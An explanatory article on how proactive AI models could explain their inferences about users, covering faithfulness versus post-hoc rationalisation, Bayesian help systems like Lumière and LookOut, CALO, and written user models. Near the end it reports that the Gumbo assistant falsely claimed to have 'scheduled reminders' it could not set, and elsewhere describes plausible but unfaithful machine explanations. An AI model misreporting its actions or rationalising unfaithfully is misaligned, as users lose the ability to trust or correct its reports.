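# Explaining in plain language why an AI assistant inferred what a user wants

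## What an assistant would have to explain

A proactive assistant is an AI assistant that suggests or does things without being asked at that moment. It might offer to rebook a flight after the airline's cancellation email arrives, or suggest a restaurant because the calendar shows a free evening. Each such suggestion or action is called an initiative. It is based on an inferred intent, which is what the system concludes the user wants or needs, as opposed to what the user said. Assistants infer intent from mail, calendars, past chats and screens. The information a system holds about a person and uses to make these inferences is its user model, which can consist of probabilities, written sentences, stored memories or numbers inside a neural network.

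Someone who receives a suggestion that an assistant makes on its own initiative may want to know the reason for it. A language model can write a convincing reason for nearly any suggestion, so most of the difficulty is in determining whether that reason actually produced the suggestion.

Google gives an example from a Gemini feature, in beta testing in January 2026, that draws on the user's Gmail, photos and other apps. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes a known error of this feature. The model finds a receipt for concert tickets in the user's email, concludes that she enjoys heavy metal and suggests concerts nearby, but she bought the tickets as a birthday present for her brother.

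Google's outline stops there. Suppose also that the receipt is from March and that the assistant saved the sentence "enjoys heavy metal". Then, on a Thursday in May, it sends her a message about a metal band playing near her home on Saturday evening, when her calendar shows she is free.

### Five steps behind one suggestion

*Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes anticipation in such systems as a pipeline in which the system infers a coming need from context or behaviour and steps in before the user asks. An explanation needs to divide this into smaller steps: the system observes data, updates its user model, infers an intent, decides whether to act now, and words a message.

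An assistant works from only part of the user's data. Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at a time, and a user's mail and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Venkatachary explains that the system therefore searches for relevant items and puts them in the model's working memory. That selection included the receipt but may have left out a message to the brother about his birthday. Systems that monitor the user's surroundings can also pick up too much. In the user study for *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that works from sensor data, some rival systems offered help with subway advertisements while participants were looking at their phones.

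When the system updated its user model, it recorded the gift as the user's own taste. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error, in which a user asks for a restaurant for a colleague's farewell dinner and mentions that the colleague eats no meat. The assistant stores that the user is strictly vegetarian, and three weeks later it will not suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. Users judged whether an assistant should keep each of the 1,079 candidate memories in the paper's test set, and they rejected 300. Mistaking one person for another accounts for only 15 cases and inferring too much from weak evidence accounts for 55, though the concert error arguably fits both categories.

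Even if an assistant's model of a user is correct, inferring what the user wants from it is a separate step. Plenty of people enjoy heavy metal and dislike crowds, so "would like to go on Saturday" doesn't follow from "enjoys heavy metal."

The assistant would also have to explain why it decided to act. According to *Vision* (2026), an assistant can carry out an action, suggest it, ask a question, wait or stay silent. The paper adds that two equally likely guesses may deserve different treatment if one rests on a long record of this particular user and the other mainly on what people in general do. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), an agent's written instructions are to propose a task when it has high confidence and can spell out the details, and to wait when the user's intent is unclear or a notification needs no immediate action. A stored taste for heavy metal does not meet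 those conditions alone, so something else has to account for a message on that Thursday.

Wording the explanation is the last step, and it can still distort the meaning. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) specifies one plain-language sentence for "What I noticed" and another for "Why I stepped in", both without internal codes. A single line such as "because you like metal" would mix up what the assistant observed, what it inferred and why it stepped in when it did.

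A user who asks "why?" about the concert could therefore mean any of these:

| Why...? | Answer in the concert case |
|---|---|
| Why did the assistant use that receipt? | A search of the mailbox for leisure purchases returned it. |
| Why does it hold that she enjoys heavy metal? | It treated the purchase as a sign of the buyer's own taste. |
| Why did it conclude that she would want to go? | The band matched the stored taste, and the hall is close to her home. |
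| Why did the message come on Thursday? | The concert was two days away and the evening was free. |
| Why did the message call her "a metal fan"? | The model that wrote it turned a tentative guess into a description. |

The list could continue upwards. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) uses a "ladder of intentions" that runs from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom, with each level causing the one below. Near the top, the answer might be that the company built the assistant to suggest events. Montese leaves open whether reliable explanations are always possible for an agent that contains a language model.

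### Rather than what?

Asking what the user had expected helps an assistant find out which answer she wants. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, argues that when people ask why P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than Q. P is the fact and Q, which is often unspoken, is the foil. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot accounts for either.

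The concert suggestion has foils too. If the user asks why the assistant suggested metal rather than jazz, it can point to the receipt. If she asks why it sent a message at all, the receipt isn't enough, because it had been in her mailbox since March without prompting one. The assistant would have to add that there was a concert nearby and that she was free on Saturday. If she asks why it didn't first check whether she likes metal, it would have to explain whatever rule the system uses to choose between asking and suggesting.

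Philosophers dispute whether every explanation says why one thing happened rather than another, called the foil. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts it and thinks older theories could handle contrasts. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber see no hidden foil in plain questions, which people typically ask because they are curious how some fact came about. A designer can leave this open, since a suggestion that surprises the user has a foil almost by definition. But the user may not say what the foil is, and Miller concedes that getting her to do so may be infeasible.

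People also explain an event by picking one or two of its many causes, preferring abnormal ones. For example, they say the Challenger shuttle exploded "because of faulty seals", although the explosion also required oxygen in the atmosphere.

Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, studied what people select when they explain a guess about somebody else's goal, which is close to an assistant's position. They had 36 people watch a player push boxes around in the puzzle game Sokoban, guess where the boxes were going and explain the guess. They also analysed commentary on professional matches of the strategy game StarCraft. A recurring element was a single telling observation, such as the side of a box on which the player stood, and speakers marked their doubts with words like "I suspect". The program that the researchers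 then built picks out the observation with the greatest weight of evidence. For an observation *e* and a hypothesis *h*, the standard definition is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ],

the logarithm of how many times likelier the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The program's explanations agreed with human ones in over 73 per cent of Sokoban scenarios. That is encouraging, though Sokoban offers a handful of possible goals and hides nothing from the observer, and a mailbox is nothing like that.

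The weight of a piece of evidence is also different from the assistant's confidence in its guess. Suppose that one user in ten enjoys heavy metal, and that in a given year one fan in ten buys concert tickets online, while one non-fan in a hundred buys them as a gift. A ticket receipt in a user's mailbox then multiplies the odds that the user is a fan by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a probability of about 53 per cent. Even if the receipt is the best evidence in the mailbox, the guess is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

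### The contents of a full answer

Put the steps and the foils together and a full answer has to contain the following:

- the evidence that the system used, and whether anything else supported it;
- the intent that it inferred, and how confidently;
- why it acted rather than waited or asked;
- what would have changed the outcome;
- how the user can correct it.

Confidence is hard to convey. Miller finds that statistics do not satisfy people unless a cause comes with them, so telling the user that a guess is based on "one receipt and nothing else" will probably be more informative than "53 per cent". In a design pattern for explaining single decisions, Microsoft warns against giving explanations when the system's confidence is low and recommends communicating the uncertainty instead. A proactive assistant should do both, because weak guesses are the ones the user most needs to be able to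 correct, and to do that she has to know what they were based on.

The foil (the alternative outcome) is easy to confuse with what would have changed the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify a minimal change to the input that would have led to another outcome. For example, "I suggested metal rather than jazz because of the receipt" is contrastive, while "Without the receipt, I would have made no suggestion" is counterfactual.

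The correction a user needs to make depends on which step went wrong. "Those tickets were a gift" corrects how the assistant read the receipt. "I like metal but hate concerts" keeps the stored taste but corrects what the assistant inferred from it. Swiping the message away doesn't show which step was wrong, and *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) cautions against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference, since the user may have been busy. Deleting the saved sentence may not help for long if the receipt stays in the mailbox, because the system can draw the same conclusion again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a model can still infer the user's location after two messages are removed from a conversation, because two others reveal it. Google lets users correct Gemini in a prompt, but Venkatachary admits that the model sometimes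 misses the correction.

Users are unlikely to want to read all this under every suggestion, and Microsoft lists too much information among the common pitfalls. A sensible design would show the one cause that explains why the assistant made this inference rather than the alternative the user most likely had in mind, and make the rest easy to find.

### Three explanations of the same suggestion

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that people tend to run together. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Either quality can occur without the other. Consider three messages that the assistant might show to the user who asks about the concert:

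> "You bought tickets to a metal concert in March, so I inferred that you probably like metal. That receipt is my only evidence. I wrote now because the hall is close and you're free on Saturday; otherwise I would have waited. If you tell me the tickets were for someone else, I'll drop the idea."

> "You bought tickets to a metal concert in March, and this band plays in the same style. The hall is also close to your home, so I thought you might enjoy this concert. If you would like other suggestions, you can tell me which kinds of music you prefer and I will look for those."

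> "You have been searching for things to do at the weekend, and you often play rock while you work. This concert fits both, and the hall is close to your home. If you tell me you would rather stay in on Saturday, I will not suggest any more events this week."

The message that lists the receipt as the only evidence is faithful. The one about another evening of live music is true but incomplete, because it omits how little evidence the system had and that the free Saturday determined the timing. The one about weekend searches is a rationalisation. Even if she did make those searches and does play rock, the system used neither fact. A language model wrote the message afterwards, when it was given the suggestion and her data and told to supply a reason.

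A post-hoc rationalisation is a plausible explanation, composed after the fact, that does not give the real cause. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to imitate how individual people behave, shows why such explanations are easy to produce. They start from a known action and work back, and many explanations fit the same action. If somebody orders orange juice in a café, "I was feeling thirsty" fits, but it would fit ordering water better, whereas "I like orange juice" explains the choice. The method keeps explanations from which a model can reconstruct the action, but Zhu and colleagues do not claim that these recover what the person really thought.

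An assistant can give a false explanation without any deceit. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares this to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions give false reasons for their behaviour and sincerely believe them. Experiments have found something similar in healthy people and language models. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts a rationalisation as a rationale that is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not as identifying the source of the decision. The harm comes when a reader mistakes it for the source. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a program's forecast of reoffending and believes the explanation attached to it, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

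The user would struggle to spot the rationalisation by reading closely, because all three messages cite true facts about her in the same tone and at about the same length. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it would not need the explanation.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's written reasoning influence later ones. They took the reasoning that two models wrote while solving school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model continue, to see which deletions changed a given later sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence out of four, on 50 questions. They were right 29 per cent of the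 time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one item, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", while the sentence stating the numbers made no difference. Arithmetic is very different from concert tips, but the participants could read the whole text, while the assistant's user has only three or four sentences.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test can sometimes settle questions that reading can't. It changes or removes one input, reruns the system and compares the outputs. The test relies on an idea Miller traces to Hume and Lewis, that C caused E if E would not have happened without C.

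Removing the receipt makes the concert suggestion disappear, as both messages that mention the receipt imply. Removing the weekend searches and the rock music doesn't change the suggestion, which is strong evidence against the message that cites them. Adding a Saturday dinner to the calendar also stops the suggestion, so the message about another evening of live music left out that the suggestion depended on the user being free that evening.

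Researchers run such tests on language models in bulk. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies a 2023 version by Atanasova and colleagues, in which the tester inserts random adjectives into the input. If the model's answer changes and its new explanation does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test gives no information about faithfulness. A model can also pass by repeating the whole input, as an assistant would if it "explained" the concert by listing forty emails. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a graded version that prevents this. It measures how far each change shifts the model's probabilities and checks whether the explanation tends to mention the changes with large effects.

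The test can mislead because language models' output varies from run to run, and a different suggestion may only reflect that variation. Levy and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the model's most likely next word. Zhang and colleagues compare answers with and without a stored memory. One judge rates the answers without knowing which ones used the memory, and a separate auditor decides whether the memory accounts for the difference.

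Backup causes are the other problem. Miller gives the example of a man who unlocks his car by remote control just after his wife has unlocked it with the key. Her key unlocked the door, but the remote would have unlocked it anyway. Similarly, if the user had also searched for the band by name, the assistant might still make the suggestion without the receipt, even though the receipt had triggered it. The tester then has to remove items in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

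Asking the assistant "was that really your reason?" does not test its explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that can refute the explanation and that the explanation cannot influence, and a second answer from the same model is not independent in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for judging faithfulness by degree, across tasks or kinds of input. For example, an assistant might explain suggestions based on a single receipt well but explain those based on years of mail poorly.

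### What the user can and cannot judge

When an assistant explains what it inferred a user wants, the person reading the explanation is also the person the guess is about. This gives her an authority over the guess that nobody has over, say, a program's label for a photo of a beetle. Her authority is only partial, since she may have no settled wish about Saturday until someone proposes something, and *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* warns that accepting a suggestion does not prove that the user benefited from it. Still, if she says she doesn't like heavy metal, the assistant has little basis for contradicting her.

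She has no privileged view of why the system made the guess. She can confirm that she searched for weekend plans, but she can't tell from her own case whether the search affected the suggestion. The company might be able to run the counterfactual test, but she can hardly do it herself, because she can't restore the system to its state on Thursday and try again without the receipt.

The user is the authority on what she wants, but her confirming a guess doesn't show that the explanation for it is faithful. Suppose that she had bought the tickets for her brother and herself, and loves the music. The guess would then be correct, and she would have no reason to question the story about weekend searches. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by whether a model's answers are correct, since an explanation should work for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. In the original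 case the guess is wrong, and the faithful message says that the assistant relied on one receipt, so she can correct it by explaining that the tickets were a present.

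## Lumière, a help system whose guesses can be explained exactly

Some assistants calculate their guesses with explicit probabilities, so explaining such a guess truthfully takes little more than reading out the calculation. Lumière, which Microsoft Research began in 1993, was an early example. It tracked what people did in Excel, estimated what they needed help with, and offered help unasked when it estimated a high enough probability that they would welcome it.

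*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype with an instrument panel that displayed the user's actions as they came in, a bar for the probability of each possible need, and another bar for the probability that the user wanted help right now. The paper describes no "why?" button, but most of the information an explanation needs is on that panel or one step back in the system.

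### What Lumière watched

Before building the model, the team ran a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. People with varying skill at Excel worked through spreadsheet tasks after being told that an experimental help system would track them and occasionally guess how to help. The advice actually came from an expert in another room, who saw a copy of the user's screen and typed suggestions without knowing what the tasks were.

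The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and bad advice caused problems. Users took it seriously and began to try out the features it mentioned. When the experts saw this, they concluded that their guess had been right and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice they became more cautious and began to write "if you are trying to do x, then...", which tells the user what the expert has inferred and lets her ignore the advice if the inference is wrong.

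The researchers drew up a list of telling signs from these sessions. Someone who opens menu after menu, or clicks on things that don't respond, is probably looking for something. Other signs were pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing a command, closing a dialog box as soon as it opens, and using a long sequence of commands where a short one would do.

Excel did not report any of this, so the team worked with its developers on a special version that passed on raw events, such as opening a menu or selecting a cell. A small programming language then combined the events into patterns, with operators for "these events in this order" or "no action for at least *t* seconds". The team gave some patterns names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". Explanations should use such names carefully. "You opened four menus in ten seconds and chose nothing" describes what the program recorded,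 but "you were lost in the menus" is an interpretation, and the user may have just been looking at the new icons.

### How actions became a probability

Lumière turned these observations into probabilities with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, usually from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables pointing to it. Once the system has observed some variables, the rules of probability determine how likely each state of the others is.

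In one small network from the project, the central variable is whether the user would welcome help. This depends on her expertise and the difficulty of the task, and it influences whether she pauses and whether she has just searched through several menus. Lumière detects the pause and the search, then infers from them how likely she is to need help. Because the network also includes distraction as a possible cause of a pause, a pause alone is ambiguous, but a menu search just before it makes a need for help the more likely explanation.

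Experts supplied the probabilities and judged how quickly an action loses its relevance. In some cases, they gave the action a half-life, measured in the number of actions the user took afterward. An explanation that cites an action would therefore have to mention how recent it was.

The full Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. If the user typed a question, the system also searched it for about 600 terms and combined the results with evidence from the user's actions. In Horvitz and colleagues' example of unrequested help, a user searches through several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and pauses. The probability that she wants help passes a threshold, and a small window opens with suggestions. The window has a "volume control" that lets her adjust the threshold. If she ignores the window, it displays a brief apology and disappears, and the system makes no further offer until its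 ranking of likely topics changes.

Little of this reached the public. The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97 in January 1997, covered far more user goals, up to thousands in each application, but its inference was cruder. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not take her competence into account. It used only a handful of recent actions, and when she typed a question it did not use even those. Microsoft also left out the part that used a probability to decide when to offer help, so users saw the results of the inference only when they asked for help. Many people remember the assistant, an animated paper clip, for interrupting them, but by this account Lumière's estimate that they needed help did not prompt those interruptions.

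### A threshold for acting on a guess

With the volume control, users had to find a sensible threshold themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate one. Its example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open, estimated the probability that the user would want to make an appointment from it, and could open the user's calendar with the details filled in.

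There are four possible outcomes, since the user either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or doesn't. Give each a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that she has the goal, given the evidence, then

expected utility of acting = *p* · u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, no goal)

expected utility of not acting = *p* · u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) · u(wait, no goal).

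Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold *t*:

*t* = *C* / (*C* + *B*), where

*C* = u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and

*B* = u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal).

*C* is the harm done by a needless action and *B* is the benefit of a welcome one. As long as both are positive, the system should act when *p* is above the threshold *t*. If a needless action does as much harm as a welcome one does good, *t* is 0.5. If it does four times as much harm, *t* is 0.8.

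The threshold can change while the evidence about the user's goal stays the same. It rises when she is deep in other work, because an unwanted interruption is then more disruptive, and falls when she is in a hurry, because a missed chance to help then does more harm. LookOut also had a separate model of timing. Horvitz found that people like to spend longer on a long message than on a short one before they accept help with it, so the program waited longer to offer help with longer messages.

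LookOut could also ask the user what she wanted. Asking usually annoys her less than an unwanted action but helps her less than a wanted one. With this option, LookOut has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

### The concert suggestion in numbers

Suppose the concert assistant worked this way. A proper network would have separate variables for liking heavy metal and wanting to go out on Saturday, but to keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a single goal, that the user likes the music and would welcome the suggestion. The numbers are invented and give the receipt slightly more weight than the earlier ones did.

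The starting probability, or prior, is again 0.10. Of the users who like the music, 60 per cent have a receipt like this in their mail, against 5 per cent of the others. The receipt is therefore 12 times likelier if she likes the music. By Bayes' rule,

*p* = (0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57.

Now suppose the order also carried a gift note. Among people with such a receipt, 10 per cent of those who like the music add a note, and 60 per cent of those who don't. Then

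*p* = (0.10 × 0.6 × 0.1) / (0.10 × 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.006 / 0.033 ≈ 0.18.

Suppose the utility is 1 for a welcome suggestion or for silence when she has no interest, and 0.5 for a needless suggestion or a missed concert. Then *C*, *B* and the threshold are all 0.5.

| Evidence | Odds that she has the goal | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prior | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | Silence |
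| Receipt | 12 : 9 | 0.57 | Suggestion |
| Receipt and gift note | 2 : 9 | 0.18 | Silence |
| Search of the mailbox finds no receipt | 8 : 171 | 0.04 | Silence |

If the user asks why the assistant suggested the concert, it can answer from the row for the receipt: "You bought tickets to a metal concert in March. Such receipts are 12 times more common among people who like metal, but most people don't like metal, so I thought you were only slightly more likely than not to be interested. I had no other evidence." Every clause corresponds to a number the system used.

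A user who added the gift note might ask why the assistant had not told her about the concert. The assistant found the receipt, but people who buy such tickets without liking the music are six times as likely to add a gift note as people who like it. The note lowered the probability that she likes the music to 0.18, below the 0.5 the assistant needed to mention the concert.

Answering a "what if" question requires a new calculation, which is almost instant. These questions also expose an ambiguity that is easy to miss in plain language. "What if you hadn't looked at my receipts?" returns the probability to the prior of 0.10. "What if I had never bought those tickets?" lowers it to 0.04, because finding no receipt after a search is evidence against the purchase. The assistant would have kept quiet in both cases, but with a lower threshold it might have spoken up in the first case only.

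The suggestion was also fragile. With the receipt alone, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour, so the system would not have sent the message if it had also observed something over a third more likely among people who dislike metal than among people who like it. The system can test such changes in the evidence exactly, because the same inputs always give the same probability.

The utilities can explain why the message came on Thursday. On Monday the assistant still had several days to mention the concert, so silence did the user little harm, even if she wanted to go. If the value of silence when she wants to go is 0.7 on Monday instead of 0.5, *B* shrinks to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, which is more than 0.57. By Thursday that value and the threshold have both dropped to 0.5. The assistant had learned nothing new about her taste, so a faithful answer would have to say that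 it wrote because time was running out.

She might also ask why it didn't check with her first. Suppose a question is worth 0.9 if she likes metal and 0.8 if she doesn't. With this option, the assistant should stay silent below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.75, and make the suggestion only above 0.75. At 0.57, it should have asked. The answer is then that its designers had given it no way to ask, or had set the value of asking too low.

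Such explanations can help the user correct later suggestions as well as the current one. If she often buys tickets for relatives, the assistant's figure of 5 per cent is wrong for her. If she raises it to 20 per cent, the receipt alone gives a probability of 0.25, now and the next time she buys a present. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, uses answers to "why" questions to help people fix an assistant that has learned the wrong behaviour. Its classifier multiplies evidence together much as this assistant does.

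### Which explanations helped

The answers to these questions may not be equally useful. In 2009 Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran a controlled study with over 200 participants on context-aware systems, which act on what they sense of a user's situation. Participants saw examples of a system at work, with automatically generated explanations, and were then tested on how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately.

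For the concert message, this suggests mentioning the receipt first and giving the comparison with jazz only to users who ask for it. The result does not refute Miller's view that people have an alternative in mind when they ask why, because the participants were learning how an unfamiliar system worked, not finding out why their own assistant had sent a surprising message.

Lim and Dey later ran a large controlled study of two applications, one that responded to the user's location and one that responded to sound, and varied how certain each application was. Explanations improved people's impression of an application that was very certain. They did harm when the application behaved appropriately but showed that it had not been certain.

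A user who loves metal and welcomes the concert assistant's suggestion may think less of the assistant on learning that its guess had only a 57 per cent probability of being right. A company that cares about such impressions therefore has a reason to leave the uncertainty out, although the user who bought the tickets for her brother most needs to know about it. This makes users' impressions a poor guide to how much an explanation should disclose, and later studies of explanations from recent assistants raise the same problem.

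### Explaining tasks from a record in CALO

A system can explain more than probabilities from its own workings. CALO was an office assistant built as a research project. 22 organisations contributed to it, and DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded it. McGuinness, Glass and colleagues built ICEE, a component that explained what CALO was doing while it carried out a task (*Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, 2007).

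In one example, CALO has to buy a laptop by collecting three quotes, getting a form signed and sending an order to the purchasing department. ICEE takes a snapshot of the program that runs these steps and stores it in a database. The snapshot includes the procedures under way, the conditions that allowed each one to start, and the unmet conditions for stopping. If the user asks why CALO is collecting quotes, ICEE can show that this step serves a goal she already accepts, that the conditions for starting it held, or that it isn't finished. A simple reply would be that CALO is trying to buy a laptop and that getting quotes is part of the process. ICEE then proposes follow-up questions, such as when the step will be done or what sources it used.

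The explanation is faithful because ICEE builds it from the record of the task. But the user had asked for the laptop. A proactive assistant would also have to explain how it concluded that she wanted one, and it could do that from a task record only if the system had recorded the inference too.

McGuinness and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had used CALO for about two weeks. Most distrusted results whose reasoning they couldn't see, and many said knowing the sources would let them accept a result with little or no further checking. All ten worked at SRI International, as did some of the paper's authors, and they knew in advance that the interviews would be about trust. Their answers are good evidence of what users ask for, but the interviews did not test whether ICEE's explanations made them trust CALO at the right moments.

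### Where the exactness stops

A calculation like the one for the concert describes the system's model faithfully, but the model may be wrong about the user. The assistant did arrive at 0.57, even though the woman doesn't like heavy metal. In a system like Lumière, the figure of "12 times" would come from an expert's judgment. If the search of her mailbox missed the gift note, the calculation will also leave it out, and the explanation will accurately report a conclusion based on too little evidence.

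Larger networks are also harder to explain. In the concert example, each of the two pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. In Lumière's networks, the effect of a pause depends on the other evidence. A sign that something had distracted the user, for example, would explain the pause and make a need for help less likely. No single figure can therefore describe how much the pause mattered. With 40 possible problems, let alone thousands, somebody also has to choose which observations to mention. A message that lists only the evidence in favour of a guess can be accurate and still mislead the user about how strong the case was.

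LookOut had already lost part of this transparency. Its probability came from a support vector machine, a type of classifier that learns from examples how to separate two groups. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. The threshold rule works with a probability from any source, so it still explains exactly why LookOut acted once it had one. But explaining the probability itself means explaining the weights the classifier gave to features of the text.

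Most of today's assistants don't calculate this way. A language model reads the receipt and writes the suggestion, perhaps under a written instruction to offer one only when its confidence is high, and the system need not contain a prior, a likelihood or a utility. A developer could have the model state a probability of 0.57, but that number would also be generated text and might not affect whether the assistant sends the message. Some newer systems do record their inferences about the user in sentences, which she can read and dispute.

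## General User Models, which write down their guesses about the user

A General User Model, or GUM, is a list of sentences that a program writes about one person, based on what it observes on her computer. Each sentence has a confidence score and a link to the observations behind it. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built such a model and an assistant called Gumbo, which uses it to make suggestions without being asked. Horvitz had worked on Lumière and LookOut. Gumbo applies his principle for deciding when to interrupt, but its user model is written in ordinary English instead of probability tables.

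The idea that people should be able to read and correct what a system has inferred about them is older than GUMs. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued since the 1990s for "scrutable" user models, which let a user look up what the program has stored about her, see the evidence for it and correct it. But designers had to decide in advance what such a model could contain, such as which text editor commands the user knew. A GUM has no fixed list of topics, because a language model can write a sentence about anything.

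### From screenshots to sentences

The program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks. A model that can read images turns them into text, which includes a transcript of the screen and a description of what she did across up to ten frames. A filter then estimates whether she would expect this information to end up in her user model. It should drop a bank password, for example.

A language model reads the text that remains and writes a rationale, then a sentence about the user, which Shaikh and colleagues call a proposition. In one example, the screenshots show the paper's first author switching between a draft and YouTube. The rationale is that the user appears distracted by a recipe video, and the proposition is "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing." The model then scores from 1 to 10 how well the evidence supports the proposition. It is instructed to score conservatively,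 since the user may only have glanced at what was on her screen. Another score sets how quickly the proposition becomes outdated.

The system next searches for older propositions on the same subject as the new one. If they overlap, the language model revises them together. In the paper's example, the recipe proposition has a confidence of 6, and so does a new proposition that the user messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Propositions whose confidence falls to zero stay in the store so the user can see them, but searches no longer return them by default.

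### From sentences to a suggestion

Whenever the system writes a new proposition, Gumbo retrieves related ones, gives them and their attached observations to the language model, and asks for five suggestions. For example, the propositions might be that the user is probably going to a friend's wedding in Chicago, that she owns no formal clothes, and that she has to watch her budget. Gumbo could then suggest looking for cheap suit rentals. If it can do the search without irreversible effects, it does so and shows her the results.

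To decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption, Gumbo has the language model estimate the probability *p* that the user would find it valuable. The model also rates the benefit of helping (*B*), the cost of a needless interruption (*C*₁) and the cost of failing to help when she needs it (*C*₂). Under Horvitz's threshold rule, Gumbo interrupts if

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *B* + *C*₂).

Suppose the model rates the concert suggestion at 6 for benefit, 4 for a needless interruption and 2 for a missed concert. The threshold is then 4/12, or about 33 per cent, so the assistant would send the message even if it estimated only a 40 per cent chance that she was interested.

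As with LookOut, the rule shows exactly why these numbers led to a message. But a language model generated the numbers in response to a prompt, so if the user asks why the penalty for a needless interruption is 4, there is no table or calculation behind it to show them.

### How good the sentences and suggestions were

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the user model on email. Eighteen people each gave it their 200 most recent messages and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. Participants rated 76 per cent of the propositions as accurate, including all of those to which the system had assigned the highest confidence. Two stripped-down versions of the system did about as well, at 73 and 74 per cent, though participants preferred the full system's propositions in direct comparisons.

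The full system's advantage was clearer in its confidence scores. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could not search its older propositions. Shaikh and colleagues call the system well calibrated and report that nearly all its calibration error came from underconfidence.

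That reading is generous, because a program that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. In a second study, which used screenshots, participants rated 79 per cent of propositions as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, although the difference is within the study's margin of error. A user who reads "confidence: 0.5" next to a guess about herself therefore learns less from the number than she might expect.

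The second study also tested Gumbo. Five people, who knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, ran it for a day without suggestions and then used it for four days. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. About 21 per cent were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Having a readable user model also didn't stop Gumbo from misreporting what it had done. In one case, it claimed to have "scheduled reminders" so that a participant could discreetly watch a game during working hours, although it had no access to notifications.

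### Explanation by construction

An assistant built this way might store the proposition "User enjoys heavy metal", with a link to the receipt. Gumbo has a page where users can read, edit, delete and add propositions, so the woman with the concert tickets could find that sentence. The language model that suggested the concert would have received the same sentence as input, so nobody would need to compose a reason afterwards.

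A written user model is attractive because people can inspect it just by reading it, as they can with ChatGPT's memory summary, whereas finding a user model in a neural network's activations takes special tools. Writing the model down also seems to rule out post-hoc rationalisation, since the explanation existed before the suggestion did.

But the sentence explains the suggestion only if the receipt led the system to write that sentence, and the sentence in turn led to the suggestion. A reader can't confirm either just by reading it.

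### Did the observation support the sentence?

The model writes the rationale before the proposition, so the rationale can at least influence the proposition. This is less clear after a revision, because the old proposition is already in the model's input when it writes the new rationale.

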